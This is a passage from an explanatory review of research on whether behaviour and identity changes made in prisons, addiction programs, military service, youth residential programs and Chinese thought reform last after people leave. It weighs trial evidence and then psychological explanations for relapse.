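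The trial is good evidence that aftercare in the therapeutic community worked better than the usual facility in the first year, but it doesn't show whether the benefit lasted after support ended. Both programs were meant to take about six months, but men stayed in the therapeutic community for more than ten months on average, so many spent most of the follow-up year living there. Longer stays were associated with fewer returns to prison, and if extra time in the usual facility had helped as much, the community's advantage would have been much smaller. Confinement alone is a less likely explanation for the advantage, because men in the usual facility left earlier but showed no sign of reoffending sooner.

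Leonard Jason, a psychologist at DePaul University, led trials of Oxford Houses, a much cheaper kind of support. An Oxford House is a rented or shared home that residents run and pay for themselves, and they can stay indefinitely if they avoid alcohol and drugs. *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* reports more than 3,000 such homes in the United States.

In the first trial, researchers randomly assigned 150 people leaving inpatient addiction treatment to an Oxford House or to usual aftercare, such as outpatient treatment and self-help groups. Most were women. After two years, 31.3 percent of the Oxford House group had used alcohol or drugs, compared with 64.8 percent of the usual-aftercare group, according to DePaul University. The Oxford House group's average monthly income was $989, compared with $440, and 3 percent had been incarcerated, compared with 9 percent.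 With about 75 people in each group, the difference in incarceration is only four or five people, but the difference in substance use is large.

According to NREPP's *Oxford House Model*, researchers also asked someone close to each participant about the participant's substance use at the two-year interview. If that person reported use that the participant denied, the researchers counted the participant as using. This makes it less likely that Oxford House residents had merely learned to give the right answers.

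Many residents had moved out on good terms by then, according to Vilsaint, Tansey and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery housing for substance use disorder*, so the benefit probably did not depend entirely on still living in the house. (Their review also gives abstinence rates of 65 and 31 percent for this trial, but these appear to be the rates of substance use with the groups reversed. The correct figures would be about 69 and 35 percent.)

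Jason's second trial had less encouraging results. It compared Oxford Houses, a therapeutic community and usual aftercare for 270 people with criminal records, mostly men. Over two years, 66 percent of the Oxford House group avoided alcohol entirely, compared with 40 percent of the therapeutic community group and 49 percent of the usual aftercare group. The Oxford House group also worked more days, but the original analysis found no significant difference in drug abstinence or incarceration.

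Doleac, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Which prisoner reentry programs work?*, reanalysed the data and reached more negative conclusions. Assignment to an Oxford House increased time behind bars by 2.3 days a month compared with usual care, though it may also have increased employment. Assignment to the therapeutic community reduced work by 2.3 days a month and income by $238 a month. Neither option significantly reduced the number of days people drank or used drugs.

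The reanalysis shows how easily researchers can spoil a randomized trial. The Pennsylvania researchers adjusted for whether people completed the program. Doleac and colleagues advise never doing this and recommend intention-to-treat analysis.

The finding that Oxford Houses increased incarceration also calls for caution. Researchers lost touch with about a fifth of participants, who may have fared differently from the rest. Doleac and colleagues warn that when a study tests many outcomes, some will appear significant by chance. Still, the second trial gives no good reason to think that Oxford Houses keep former prisoners out of prison, even if they help some people stay sober.

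Vilsaint and colleagues describe one other randomized trial of recovery housing, with 243 people who had just completed opioid detoxification. Over up to six months of follow-up, 37 percent of those given housing were abstinent from drugs, compared with 13 percent in usual care. Adding a treatment program that rewarded progress raised the figure to 50 percent. Neither housing group committed significantly less crime than the usual care group.

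Halfway houses serve a similar purpose for people leaving prison, but with official supervision. In *The Effects of Halfway Houses on Criminal Recidivism*, Wong, Neilsen and colleagues (2025) pooled nine studies and found no difference between residents and comparison groups in arrests, convictions or incarceration. In California's LEAD boot camp, close supervision after release was not enough to reduce reoffending. The average for halfway houses suggests that adding a place to live does not reliably reduce it either, although that average may hide differences between good and bad houses.

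Straight Talk on Evidence concludes that well-designed randomized trials of re-entry services, such as case management and temporary jobs, have also mostly produced disappointing results. It considers the Amity and Colorado trials promising but notes weaknesses such as small samples, short follow-ups and reliance on a single site.

### Does aftercare preserve change or produce it?

Support after release may help people without preserving any change made in the institution. It could change even people who had no earlier treatment, or keep people out of trouble while it lasts. If it works by preserving earlier change, it should help people who were treated inside more than people who were not.

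Few studies have properly tested whether continued support after release makes the change last. In the Colorado trial, only 13 percent of men who had the therapeutic community both in prison and on parole were reimprisoned, the lowest rate of any combination. But the added benefit of combining the two was not statistically significant, and prison treatment had not been randomly assigned. In Delaware, the work-release program, CREST, seemed to help people who had never been through the prison program, KEY. Whitten reports that treatment during work release halved the likelihood of relapse, while earlier treatment made no significant difference.

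Research that pools many studies finds that aftercare adds only a small benefit. Drug and Alcohol Findings cites one analysis in which continuing care raised the average reduction in reoffending after a prison therapeutic community from about 5 percent to about 7 percent. Another found that mandatory aftercare reduced crime by only a small, non-significant amount. Mandatory programs are particularly informative because people can't choose whether to attend, which removes one source of selection bias. The evidence on drug use is more favourable. In a 2006 analysis, also described by Drug and Alcohol Findings, prison communities reduced relapse only where aftercare was mandatory.

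A newer review of residential addiction treatment more generally, Naeem, Rasheed and Ali's *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment* (2026), collected 61 studies with 18,693 participants. In a pooled analysis of eight of them, continuing care and other efforts to prevent relapse increased abstinence (risk ratio 1.13, interval 1.03 to 1.25). Unlike an odds ratio, a risk ratio compares percentages directly, so if 40 of every 100 people stayed abstinent without the extra help, about 45 would with it.

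That estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Naeem and colleagues classify 60 of the 61 studies as cohort studies, which follow people without randomly assigning them to treatment. People who accepted more help may therefore have been more likely to stay abstinent anyway. Results also varied widely between studies. A second, similar analysis in the review gives a risk ratio of 1.37, which would mean about 55 abstinent people in 100 rather than the 45 implied by the first analysis. One study appears in both analyses, with no effect in the first and a 69 percent increase in abstinence in the second. Only two of the 61 studies examined prison or other mandatory settings, so the review adds little about former prisoners.

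*Social‐Therapeutic Custodial Treatment of Individuals Who Committed Sexual Offences* (Lösel, Link and Carl, 2026) is the most direct comparison of people who were and were not treated in prison, though it concerns a different kind of offender. The study followed 1,245 men in Bavaria for an average of 9.3 years after their release from sentences of more than two years for sexual offences. Some had spent about two years in social-therapeutic units, which resemble therapeutic communities in some ways and combine psychotherapy with work, training and gradual preparation for release. Others had received individual or group treatment in ordinary prisons, or no treatment.

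Courts or other authorities had ordered 77 percent of the men to attend outpatient treatment after release, usually a session with a psychotherapist every week or two and help from social workers. Among men who had received no treatment in prison, those with an order had about half the odds of reoffending of those without one (odds ratio 0.51). If 50 of every 100 men without an order reoffended, about 34 of every 100 with one would. Men who had been treated in ordinary prisons showed a similar pattern, though it was not quite statistically significant. Among men from the social-therapeutic units, an order made no difference.

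If aftercare mainly preserved change made inside, one would expect the opposite. The result suggests that outpatient treatment may replace treatment in prison better than it reinforces it. But the orders were not assigned at random. Younger men, men whose victims were all children and men already treated in prison were more likely to receive them. Lösel and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the authorities may have known things about the men that were not in the records. An order also doesn't show how much treatment a man attended. And most men from the units had an order, which left relatively few without one for comparison.

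One possible explanation is that the units had already taught these men what outpatient treatment had to offer. Yet 40.1 percent of men from the units reoffended, compared with 41.3 percent of similar untreated men, so there is little sign that the units had changed their behaviour. That comparison may understate the units' effect, because many of the untreated men must also have had treatment orders, and outpatient treatment may have reduced their reoffending.

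## Do military service, residential youth programs and political re-education leave lasting marks?

Most people in the programs described so far had committed crimes or were addicted to drugs, and researchers judged the programs by whether participants reoffended or relapsed. The disappointing results might therefore show only that crime and addiction are hard to change. Armies, residential youth programs and re-education camps have used similar methods on much broader groups. If change made in a closed institution generally fails to last, it should fail to last in these groups too.

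Military training has an advantage over the correctional boot camps that copied it, because recruits go on to units where officers expect the same obedience, neatness and early rising every day, while prisoners go home to places where nobody requires the drill they learned. But because soldiers stay in a setting that enforces these habits, their good conduct there is weak evidence of how they will behave as civilians. Researchers therefore need to study soldiers after they leave, and conscripts are especially useful because most of them leave within a year or two.

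### How a draft lottery removes selection

A simple comparison of men who served with men who did not would be misleading. In Sweden, men who scored high on ability tests were the most likely to serve, so former soldiers would probably have committed fewer crimes than other men even if service had no effect. In Argentina, some middle- and upper-class men used influence and faked medical conditions to avoid serving, which could make the men who served look worse.

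In *Conscription and Crime*, Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2011) used Argentina's draft lottery to get around this problem. Each year, officials publicly drew a thousand numbered balls, one for every possible combination of the last three digits of a man's national identity number. They later announced a cutoff, and men whose numbers were above it had to serve if they passed a medical examination. The draw did not depend on a man's character or upbringing, so the men above and below the cutoff should have been alike on average.

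Not everyone with a high number served, and a few men with low numbers volunteered. The researchers therefore first compared everyone with a high number to everyone with a low one, whether or not they served (an intention-to-treat analysis), and then adjusted for how much the number changed a man's chance of serving.

| Argentine men born 1958–62 | Served | Criminal record, per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
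| Low lottery number | 4% | About 68 |
| High lottery number | 70% | About 70 |

Before rounding, the gap in criminal records was 1.8 per 1,000 men. Of every 100 men with a high number, only 66 served because of it. If the number affected crime only by sending men into the armed forces, those 66 account for the whole gap. Service therefore led to 1.8 divided by 0.66, or about 2.7, extra criminal records per 1,000 such men, an increase of about 4 percent.

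The calculation would be wrong if drawing a high number affected men in some way other than making them serve, for example by demoralizing them. Men born in 1976 provide a check because they drew numbers, but the government abolished conscription before they had to serve. Among them, Galiani and colleagues found no significant difference in criminal records between those who drew high and low numbers. The estimate still applies only to men whose service depended on the lottery. Service might have affected volunteers differently, as well as men who would have failed the medical examination whatever their number.

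An increase of 4 percent is small, but politicians in several countries have proposed conscription as a way to reduce crime, and these results suggest it does the opposite. The evidence is weaker for peacetime service. Some of the men served during the 1982 Falklands War, and when the researchers analyzed them separately, the effect among the rest was smaller and only marginally significant. They found no significant effect among older generations, who had served at 21 instead of 18.

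The main records also contain no dates. They show only whether a court had prosecuted or convicted a man as an adult by 2005, when the men in the table were in their forties, so a burst of offending soon after discharge would look the same as a slightly higher risk throughout life. The Argentine lottery is therefore good evidence that service did not reform these men, but it can't show how long any harmful effect lasted.

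Galiani and colleagues suspect that service did harm by delaying men's entry into work. The extra offences were mainly property crime and white-collar crime such as fraud, and the effect was larger for men assigned by number to the navy, who served two years instead of one. But the long-term damage to men's working lives seems too small to explain much of the harm. Among men born between 1958 and 1965, service reduced hourly earnings two decades later by less than 1 percent.

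### Conscription and crime in Sweden and Denmark

Chance affected who served in Sweden, even without a draft lottery. After a young man took the army's tests, an official reviewed his results and decided whether he should serve. Some officials sent many more men into service than others, and men did not choose their official. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2019), in *The Causal Effect of Military Conscription on Crime*, used this random assignment as the Argentine researchers used the lottery.

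A Swedish study found that military service increased crime between the ages of 23 and 30, mainly among men who came from poor families or had offended before serving. Hjalmarsson's *Social Policies as Crime Control* (2022), written for the Swedish research institute SNS, puts the increase in the probability of a conviction at 32 percent. This is much larger than the Argentine estimate, but the two measure different things. The Swedish figure covers the years just after service and describes borderline candidates, whose service depended on which official they happened to get.

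Men with criminal histories committed fewer offences while they were in the army, much as conduct improved inside many boot camps. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist report in their VoxEU summary that the reduction was largest for drug, alcohol and traffic offences. After leaving, the men behaved worse than they would have without service. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist attribute much of the later crime to the other young men whom conscripts met in the army. Service also reduced the incomes of disadvantaged men but raised those of men from better-off families.

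The best evidence that an army can reform young offenders comes from Denmark, which drafts men by lottery. In *Does Peacetime Military Service Affect Crime?*, Albæk, Leth-Petersen and colleagues (2013) studied 11,563 men born in 1964, of whom 956 had been convicted before they were old enough to serve. Among these 956, service reduced property crime for up to five years after it began. Most of that period was after discharge, since regular service lasted only 3 to 12 months. Service had no effect on violent crime, or on crime by men without earlier convictions.

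Better job prospects are unlikely to explain the reduction, because service did not improve the men's education or employment and lowered their earnings for up to four years afterwards. Albæk and colleagues therefore suggest that service may have changed young offenders' attitudes to crime. If so, the resocialization carried over into civilian life, though the effect apparently faded within a few years.

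The result did not hold among younger men. Lyk-Jensen (2018), also titled *Does peacetime military service affect crime?*, used the Danish lottery to study all eligible men born between 1976 and 1983. Service had no effect on their crime, even among juvenile offenders. Danish service may have changed in the intervening years, or the earlier result may have been a chance finding in a fairly small group. Together, the Swedish and Danish studies give governments little reason to expect conscription to reduce reoffending among young offenders.

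Research on wartime service is also inconsistent. SNS cites several studies that found more violent crime among American men drafted for Vietnam, but a comparable Australian study found no such effect. According to VoxEU, American draftees at first earned less than men who had not been drafted, but had caught up by the age of 50.

### Personality and beliefs after the army

Crime is a poor measure of whether soldiers keep what the army taught them, because armies don't train people mainly to obey the criminal law. Personality and beliefs are closer to what military training tries to change.

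Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, followed young German men who did either military or civilian service after leaving school. Men who were less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative, were more likely to choose the army. To reduce the resulting bias, the researchers matched soldiers with civilians whose personalities had been similar before service. According to Fradera (2012), in *Be all you can be*, this left 241 soldiers and 628 civilians. Military service lasted nine months, including three months of training.

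Both groups became less anxious, more conscientious and more agreeable, as young adults generally do. They differed only in agreeableness, which rose by 0.21 standard deviations among the soldiers and 0.32 among the civilians in the two years after the first measurement. Someone who had studied only the soldiers might well have credited the army with making them more conscientious and agreeable.

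Five years after training, when many were at university or in ordinary jobs, the soldiers were still less agreeable than the matched men who had done civilian service. But matching can remove only the differences that researchers measure, and men who refused to carry weapons may have differed from soldiers in ways that a personality test does not capture. Their nine months of caring work in civilian service may also have made them more agreeable, which would explain part of the gap.

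Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, did not find the same effect in a national survey that covered all types of school, whereas the earlier study included only students on course for university. Agreeableness rose slightly among soldiers and fell slightly among civilians, but the difference was not significant. However, with only 129 men, they could have reliably detected only an effect at least four times as large as the one Jackson and colleagues reported, by a rough calculation. The effect on agreeableness remains plausible but unconfirmed.

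The Argentine lottery provides stronger evidence on beliefs. For *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020) emailed a survey to about 19,000 men in 2018, at least 24 years after the last of them could have served, and received 1,133 replies. Their estimates imply that service raised the share of men who would accept a coup against an elected government from about 7 to 25 percent, support for the right to bear arms from about 16 to 31 percent, and support for compulsory military service from about 44 to 61 percent. The effects on personality were smaller. For example, men who had served scored 5.4 percentage points lower on tolerance.

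The 6 percent response rate would bias the comparison between men with high and low lottery numbers only if those numbers affected who replied. The invitation did not mention conscription, and men with high numbers made up 49 percent of those who replied, close to their 48 percent share of the population. Men with little education were underrepresented, so the results may not apply to them.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In this sample, a high number increased a man's chance of having served by only about 40 percentage points, so the difference in support for coups between men with high and low numbers must have been about 7 points, which the researchers scaled up to 18. Four of the ten traits and beliefs they tested showed no significant effect, although all ten estimates were in the expected direction. Because they surveyed the men only once, nobody knows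 whether the effects were larger earlier.

Still, after a year or two in uniform and several decades as civilians, these men held views that remained closer to the army's. Such opinions may last partly because ordinary life seldom tests them. A man can keep believing that a coup is sometimes justified without having to act on it, while a man who has given up stealing has to keep refusing opportunities.

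### Achievement Place

Achievement Place, a group home for delinquent boys that opened in Kansas in the late 1960s, was much less isolated than a barracks. A married couple lived with about six to eight boys, taught them social and practical skills, and gave or took away points that the boys exchanged for privileges. The boys went to local schools and could visit their families. If institutions fail mainly because they cut people off from ordinary life, a home like this should have done better than more isolated programs.

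*An Evaluation of Teaching-Family (Achievement Place) Group Homes for Juvenile Offenders* (Kirigin, Braukmann and colleagues, 1982) compared the original Achievement Place home and 12 others on the same model with nine ordinary group homes. Fewer of the young people in the Achievement Place homes allegedly committed crimes during their stay, and the number of alleged crimes was also lower. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups on any measure in the year after the young people left.

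The evaluators had not randomly assigned young people to the homes, so the early advantage could have come from differences in who was sent there. But selection alone would not easily explain why the advantage disappeared when they left. More likely, the couple's attention and the points affected behaviour only while they continued. The researchers could not tell whether the change had failed to transfer or had faded within months. The ordinary group homes may also have helped, so the comparison does not show that the homes being evaluated were useless.

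Montrose Wolf, one of the program's founders, and his colleagues later argued that serious delinquency might be more like a lasting disability than a problem that a short treatment could cure. They proposed that some young people should live with specially trained foster families for years. Dederich had drawn a similar conclusion about addicts at Synanon, though a foster family is a far less drastic form of permanent support.

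### Youth ChalleNGe and Job Corps

The National Guard Youth ChalleNGe program looks like a boot camp, but it recruits school dropouts who volunteer, and it puts more weight on education. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs describes it as quasi-military. Participants go through two weeks of orientation and 20 weeks of residential training, then spend a year back in the community with a mentor's support.

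*Evaluation of the National Guard Youth ChalleNGe Program*, by the research organization MDRC, compared participants at ten sites with a randomly chosen control group. After three years, participants were more likely to have a high school diploma or equivalent (GED), to have earned college credits and to be working, and they earned 20 percent more. By then, the residential stage had been over for about two and a half years and the mentoring for about a year and a half, so the benefits outlasted the program.

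Conduct improved less clearly. In *Staying on Course* (2011), MDRC's full report on the three-year results, Millenky and colleagues found few significant differences between the groups in crime or delinquency. A quasi-military program can evidently improve young people's qualifications and jobs without making them noticeably more law-abiding.

Researchers have followed the Job Corps trial for much longer. Job Corps gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 job training and general education, and most of them live at a training centre during the program. In the mid-1990s, the study team randomly assigned eligible applicants from across the United States to a group that could enrol or a control group that could not. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the control group could still use other programs near their homes, so the trial measures what Job Corps added to the help already available.

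*Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) followed a sample of 15,400 people using four years of surveys and nine years of tax records. Job Corps increased education, reduced crime and raised earnings for several years after people left. According to the tax records, the earnings gains then disappeared, except among the oldest participants.

The reduction in crime also came mostly early. Within four years, police had arrested about 29 percent of the program group and 33 percent of the control group, according to an earlier summary of the trial (Burghardt and colleagues, 2001). The difference was largest in the first year, when many in the program group were still living at the centres and had less opportunity to get into trouble.

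The difference between age groups remained after 20 years. Schochet (2018), in *National Job Corps Study*, found that people who applied at ages 20 to 24 were about 4.2 percentage points more likely than their controls to be employed between 2013 and 2015. Those who applied at 16 to 19 gained nothing in employment or earnings between the tenth and twentieth years. In *Long‐Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program*, Schochet (2021) also reported that the older group was 40 percent less likely to receive disability benefits.

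Straight Talk on Evidence objected that the 2021 paper's abstract reported its findings selectively, and that the trial had not shown that Job Corps works in the long term. The objection has some merit, because the study tested several outcomes in several age groups, and some of the significant results may be due to chance. The advantage for older applicants had already appeared after nine years, so the later researchers are less likely to have found it by searching through many results. But both follow-ups used the same people, so a chance difference between the older applicants and their controls in the 1990s could have affected both results.

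The Civilian Conservation Corps, a forerunner of Job Corps, put unemployed young men to work in camps during the Depression. Aizer, Early and colleagues found that men who served longer did no better in employment or wages in the short term, but lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern among younger Job Corps participants. Length of service was not randomly assigned, so the result depends on how well the study corrected for other differences between men who served longer and those who left sooner. The men also grew taller and were healthier, so regular meals may have mattered as much as any new habits.

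Credentials seem to last better than changes in conduct, partly because a person who earns a diploma keeps it for life but has to keep up any improvement in behaviour. Employers also reward a diploma long after the program has stopped rewarding good behaviour. The gap in credentials between participants and the control group can still shrink or disappear if members of the control group earn them later. Gains in earnings are less secure, since people can lose jobs and other workers can catch up. In the Job Corps trial, those gains lasted for one age group at most.

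### Prisoners of Chinese thought reform

Political re-education is the most direct attempt to replace a person's view of themselves, and the evidence on it is the weakest. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described interviews he held in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s with 40 people who had gone through re-education in Communist China. Twenty-five were Westerners the Chinese had imprisoned, including missionaries, and 15 were Chinese intellectuals.

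The Westerners described long interrogations and cellmates who denounced them for hours at a time. The cellmates had to show progress in their own reform, so they had good reason to be harsh. The pressure eased when a prisoner began to confess. Prisoners then spent months or years in group study and self-criticism, learning to judge their past from what the authorities called the people's standpoint, from which a conversation with a diplomat could count as espionage.

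Some of the Westerners were still repeating their captors' views when they reached Hong Kong, and many were confused about what they believed. Very few became lasting converts. Lifton saw some of them again several years later and found that most had moved further away from Chinese communism. But some still felt guilt or fear, and some thought they had become more sensitive to other people or more honest about their own faults.

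Edgar Schein, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about American soldiers he interviewed in 1953 as they returned from Chinese-run prison camps in Korea. The Chinese had separated leaders from their men, held back encouraging letters, rewarded informers and made prisoners attend political lectures. Many prisoners cooperated to some extent, such as by signing peace petitions, but few came to believe in communism. Of roughly 4,400 Americans who survived captivity, 21 refused to go home, or about one in 200. Most of the 21 left China in the following years.

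Refusing to go home is a crude measure of conversion. Some of the 21 who refused had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear punishment in the United States, and a sincere convert might have gone home to promote communism. Seeming converted had been safer in the camp, but on the ship home former prisoners had a strong motive to play down any sympathy for communism when they spoke to American officers. Schein's interviews could therefore have missed some real change.

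To explain why some prisoners changed more than others, Schein and colleagues (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, divided the process into three steps, which they adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

1. *Unfreezing* weakens a person's existing view of themselves. Captors cut a prisoner off from friends and news, and everyone around him insists that he is guilty, until his old beliefs become hard to maintain. He also needs some sign that it would be safe to change.
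2. *Changing* is the adoption of new beliefs. A prisoner often takes them from someone he has come to identify with, such as a cellmate who is further along in his reform.
3. *Refreezing* makes the new beliefs stable. They have to fit with the rest of the prisoner's personality, and people who matter to him have to confirm them.

On this account, most repatriated prisoners lost their new beliefs because the third step, refreezing, was incomplete. A man might have accepted his guilt in a cell where everyone agreed he was guilty, but his family and friends at home would tell him he had done nothing wrong. The model fits Lifton's cases well, but it is hard to test if the only sign of refreezing is that a belief lasted. Researchers would have to measure refreezing before prisoners went home and see whether it predicted their beliefs years later, and neither Schein nor Lifton could do that.

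Their samples were also small and far from random. Lifton's Chinese subjects had left the mainland, so they were probably among the people thought reform had persuaded least. Those it had fully persuaded were more likely to have stayed in China, where an American psychiatrist could not interview them. This is the opposite of the bias at Synanon, where visitors mostly met people who had stayed. Lifton and Schein give good reason to doubt the popular idea that brainwashing is irresistible, but they cannot show how often thought reform worked on people who kept living under the government that carried it out.

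### Which effects lasted

Effects also fade after programs other than prison and drug treatment. The advantage of the Achievement Place homes disappeared within a year, the one encouraging result for young offenders in the Danish army lasted at most five years, and most Western prisoners gave up their captors' beliefs once they were free. But some effects lasted. Argentine conscripts held more military views decades later, Youth ChalleNGe participants kept their qualifications, and older Job Corps applicants may have kept an advantage in employment for 20 years. Swedish conscripts from poor families were still committing more crimes in their twenties. The lasting benefits were mostly things that people could keep without effort or that employers continued to reward. There is little evidence that a closed institution can make people behave better for years after they leave, even when they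 were not criminals or addicts before they entered.

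## Why would an identity built inside an institution fail outside it?

Many people behave better and describe themselves differently by the end of a program, then offend or use drugs about as much as people who never attended. Sociologists and psychologists have offered five main explanations, which call for different remedies. A hypothetical case shows how hard it is to choose between the explanations.

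Ray, who is 20, spends four months in a boot camp after committing a burglary. He becomes a squad leader, keeps every rule and tells the staff that he is finished with crime. At graduation, they hold him up as a model. He moves back in with his mother, in the neighbourhood where he used to steal, and three months later police catch him breaking into a house with two old friends.

### Ray only looked changed

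Camp staff control Ray's comforts and his release date. He works out what they reward and does it, including saying what they want to hear about himself. The staff can see only what he does and says, so they credit the program with changing him. After he leaves, nobody rewards the performance, and he stops.

In *Asylums*, Goffman thought that most inmates of total institutions did what some of them called "playing it cool". They combined a show of conversion with small evasions and loyalty to other inmates, in whatever way gave them the best chance of getting out undamaged. He also thought institutions seldom changed people permanently in the way staff intended, except perhaps in some religious houses. Soon after release, in his account, people forgot much of what life inside had been like, took for granted the small freedoms they had recently worked to earn, and tended to become less bitter.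 Goffman based this on a year of observation in one mental hospital and on other people's accounts of prisons, barracks and monasteries. He did not count how many inmates played it cool or measure how quickly the effects wore off.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished mere outward conformity from two deeper kinds of change:

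- *Compliance* means going along with someone to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. The new behaviour appears only when that person can observe it.
- *Identification* means adopting a behaviour because it belongs to a relationship or role that is part of how someone sees himself. It doesn't require an observer, but it appears only when that relationship or role is on his mind.
- *Internalization* means adopting a behaviour because it fits one's own values. It can appear wherever those values are relevant.

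Ray's tidy bunk doesn't show whether he keeps it that way because an officer inspects it, because he is proud of his squad, or because he has come to value order.

In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes the experiment he used to test the distinction. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. The speaker could monitor their answers to one. For another, the speaker was on their minds but could not monitor their answers, and for the third, the speaker was neither monitoring them nor on their minds. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when the speaker could monitor their answers. Those who heard the attractive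 speaker showed a change only when the speaker was on their minds, and those who heard the credible speaker showed one on all three questionnaires.

An earlier experiment by Kelman suggests that strong pressure can get in the way of real change. Seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that contradicted their own views, then wrote essays. Those under strong pressure to agree, with a guaranteed reward, agreed most in their essays. But on a separate questionnaire, students who had been freer to choose had changed their minds more. A boot camp that gets near-perfect obedience may therefore be changing few minds. Both experiments measured opinions after a brief message, though, and four months in a camp might affect people differently.

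If Ray only complied, he should have broken rules in the camp whenever he thought he wouldn't be caught, and he should be as likely to offend in his first month at home as if he had gone to prison. Close supervision after release should also reduce his offending, because it restores the surveillance. Intensive parole did not reduce offending after California's LEAD camp, which counts against this explanation, but only somewhat, because a parole officer sees far less of a person than a drill instructor does.

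### Ray learned to behave in one place

Ray may have changed sincerely and still have learned something that worked only in the camp. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments on extinction, in which a learned behaviour weakens when it stops earning a reward. Extinguished behaviour often returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened, which psychologists call renewal.

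Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, studied it in 32 hungry rats and two kinds of box. One had striped walls and smelled of pine cleaner, while the other had plain walls, an uneven floor and a smell of lemon. The experiment had three stages:

1. For five days, each rat spent half an hour a day in one of the boxes, where pressing a lever earned food pellets.
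2. For the next four days, the lever earned nothing. Half the rats went through this stage in the same box as before, and half in the other kind. All of them gradually pressed less.
3. On the last day, each rat spent ten minutes in each kind of box. The lever still earned nothing.

Rats that learned to press a lever for food in one box and stopped in a second pressed more than ten times as often when returned to the first. Rats that learned and stopped in the same box pressed 67 percent more in the other one, where pressing had never earned them food. All 32 rats pressed more outside the box where they had stopped. In a second experiment, Bouton and colleagues gave some rats three times as many extinction sessions, in which pressing earned no food. These rats pressed less overall, but changing boxes still revived the behaviour just as strongly.

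Extinction had evidently left the original learning intact. A later review, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), argues that what an animal learns first typically carries over to new places fairly well, while later learning that conflicts with it depends more on the place. This is a problem for resocialization, which by definition comes second. Punishment has the same weakness. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* notes that animals that stop seeking a reward because of electric shocks in one place start again in the place where they first learned to seek it.

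A boot camp may suppress crime even less than the second stage suppressed lever pressing. The rats kept pressing the lever, so they could learn that it no longer got them anything. Ray had no houses to burgle in the camp, so he never learned the same about burglary.

Not every move revives old behaviour, however. Bouton and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found no renewal in rats that learned and then stopped a response in one place before moving to another. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats that had learned to respond to a signal responded less after such a move. Returning to the place of the original learning revives old behaviour more reliably, and most released prisoners make a similar return.

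Clinicians report renewal in people too. Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, examined the records of 98 patients, mostly children, whose treatment for aggression and similar behaviour included 749 changes of therapist, setting or task. They counted renewal when the behaviour in any of the three sessions after a change exceeded its level in all five sessions before it. Renewal followed 25 percent of the changes, and 71 percent of patients showed it at least once.

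Some of these cases must have been ordinary fluctuation. If behaviour varied at random and a change of therapist had no effect, the worst of eight sessions would be one of the last three 37.5 percent of the time. The expected rate in the clinic was probably lower, because treatment was reducing the behaviour and sessions with none at all could not set a new high. Without a comparison with periods when nothing changed, the 25 percent doesn't show how often the changes caused the trouble.

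*The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* argues that renewal in clinics is a temporary lapse, which continued treatment can reverse. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* also found that renewal can be brief, with lever pressing recovering for only a short time when the rats returned to the original setting. But Ray's treatment has ended and burglary still pays, so a lapse that continued treatment could have reversed could become a lasting return to crime.

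Good habits also depend on their settings. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) surveyed 115 students on their exercise, television and newspaper habits about a month before they started at a new university and again a month into the semester. They counted a habit as strong if a student had done the activity often and in stable circumstances. Students with strong exercise habits kept them up only if they still exercised in the same kind of place, such as a gym or at home. Newspaper habits survived when students continued to read with other people.

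The move also changed what controlled the behaviour. Among students with strong exercise habits, those who saw little change in their circumstances exercised about as much whether or not they intended to, while those whose circumstances had changed exercised more if they intended to. Likewise, Ray will have to want to get up at 5 a.m. in his mother's flat, because the habit will not be automatic there.

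These results are fragile. Wood and colleagues tested 12 combinations of activity and type of change. The expected pattern appeared in only two of the four combinations for exercise and two of the four for television, and one of those results was marginal. When they measured habit by frequency alone, the pattern appeared in only one of the 12. They also did not randomly assign students to keep or change their routines.

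Bouton describes rats that had pressed a lever for food so often that they kept pressing even after the food had become associated with sickness. In a different box, the same rats pressed less if the food had made them sick, which suggests that they were again pressing to get the food. If people are similar, drill may prepare them poorly for release, and practice in weighing consequences may carry over better.

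If Ray's problem is the setting, he should do better in an unfamiliar town than at home, even with the same income and kind of company. A program's effects should also last longer if it lets people practise in ordinary surroundings. Achievement Place did this by sending its boys to local schools, but its advantage disappeared within a year of their leaving.

### Nobody at home knew the new Ray

In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann argue that a person's sense of identity depends on others who treat them accordingly. A man can go on thinking of himself as important only among people who confirm it. Much of this confirmation comes from casual conversation that takes his identity for granted. Berger and Luckmann use the term "plausibility structure" for the people and social processes that keep a view of the world believable.

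Berger and Luckmann treat conversion as the model for any drastic change of identity. The convert first becomes emotionally attached to people who already hold the new worldview, much as a child is attached to its parents. He stops seeing people who would contradict them, or stops taking those people's opinions seriously. He then reinterprets the life he once thought normal as the time before he understood. Berger and Luckmann consider it easier to have a conversion experience than to go on taking it seriously, which requires a community that recognizes the convert as the new person. Old friends and relatives remain a threat to the new identity because they remember who he used to be.

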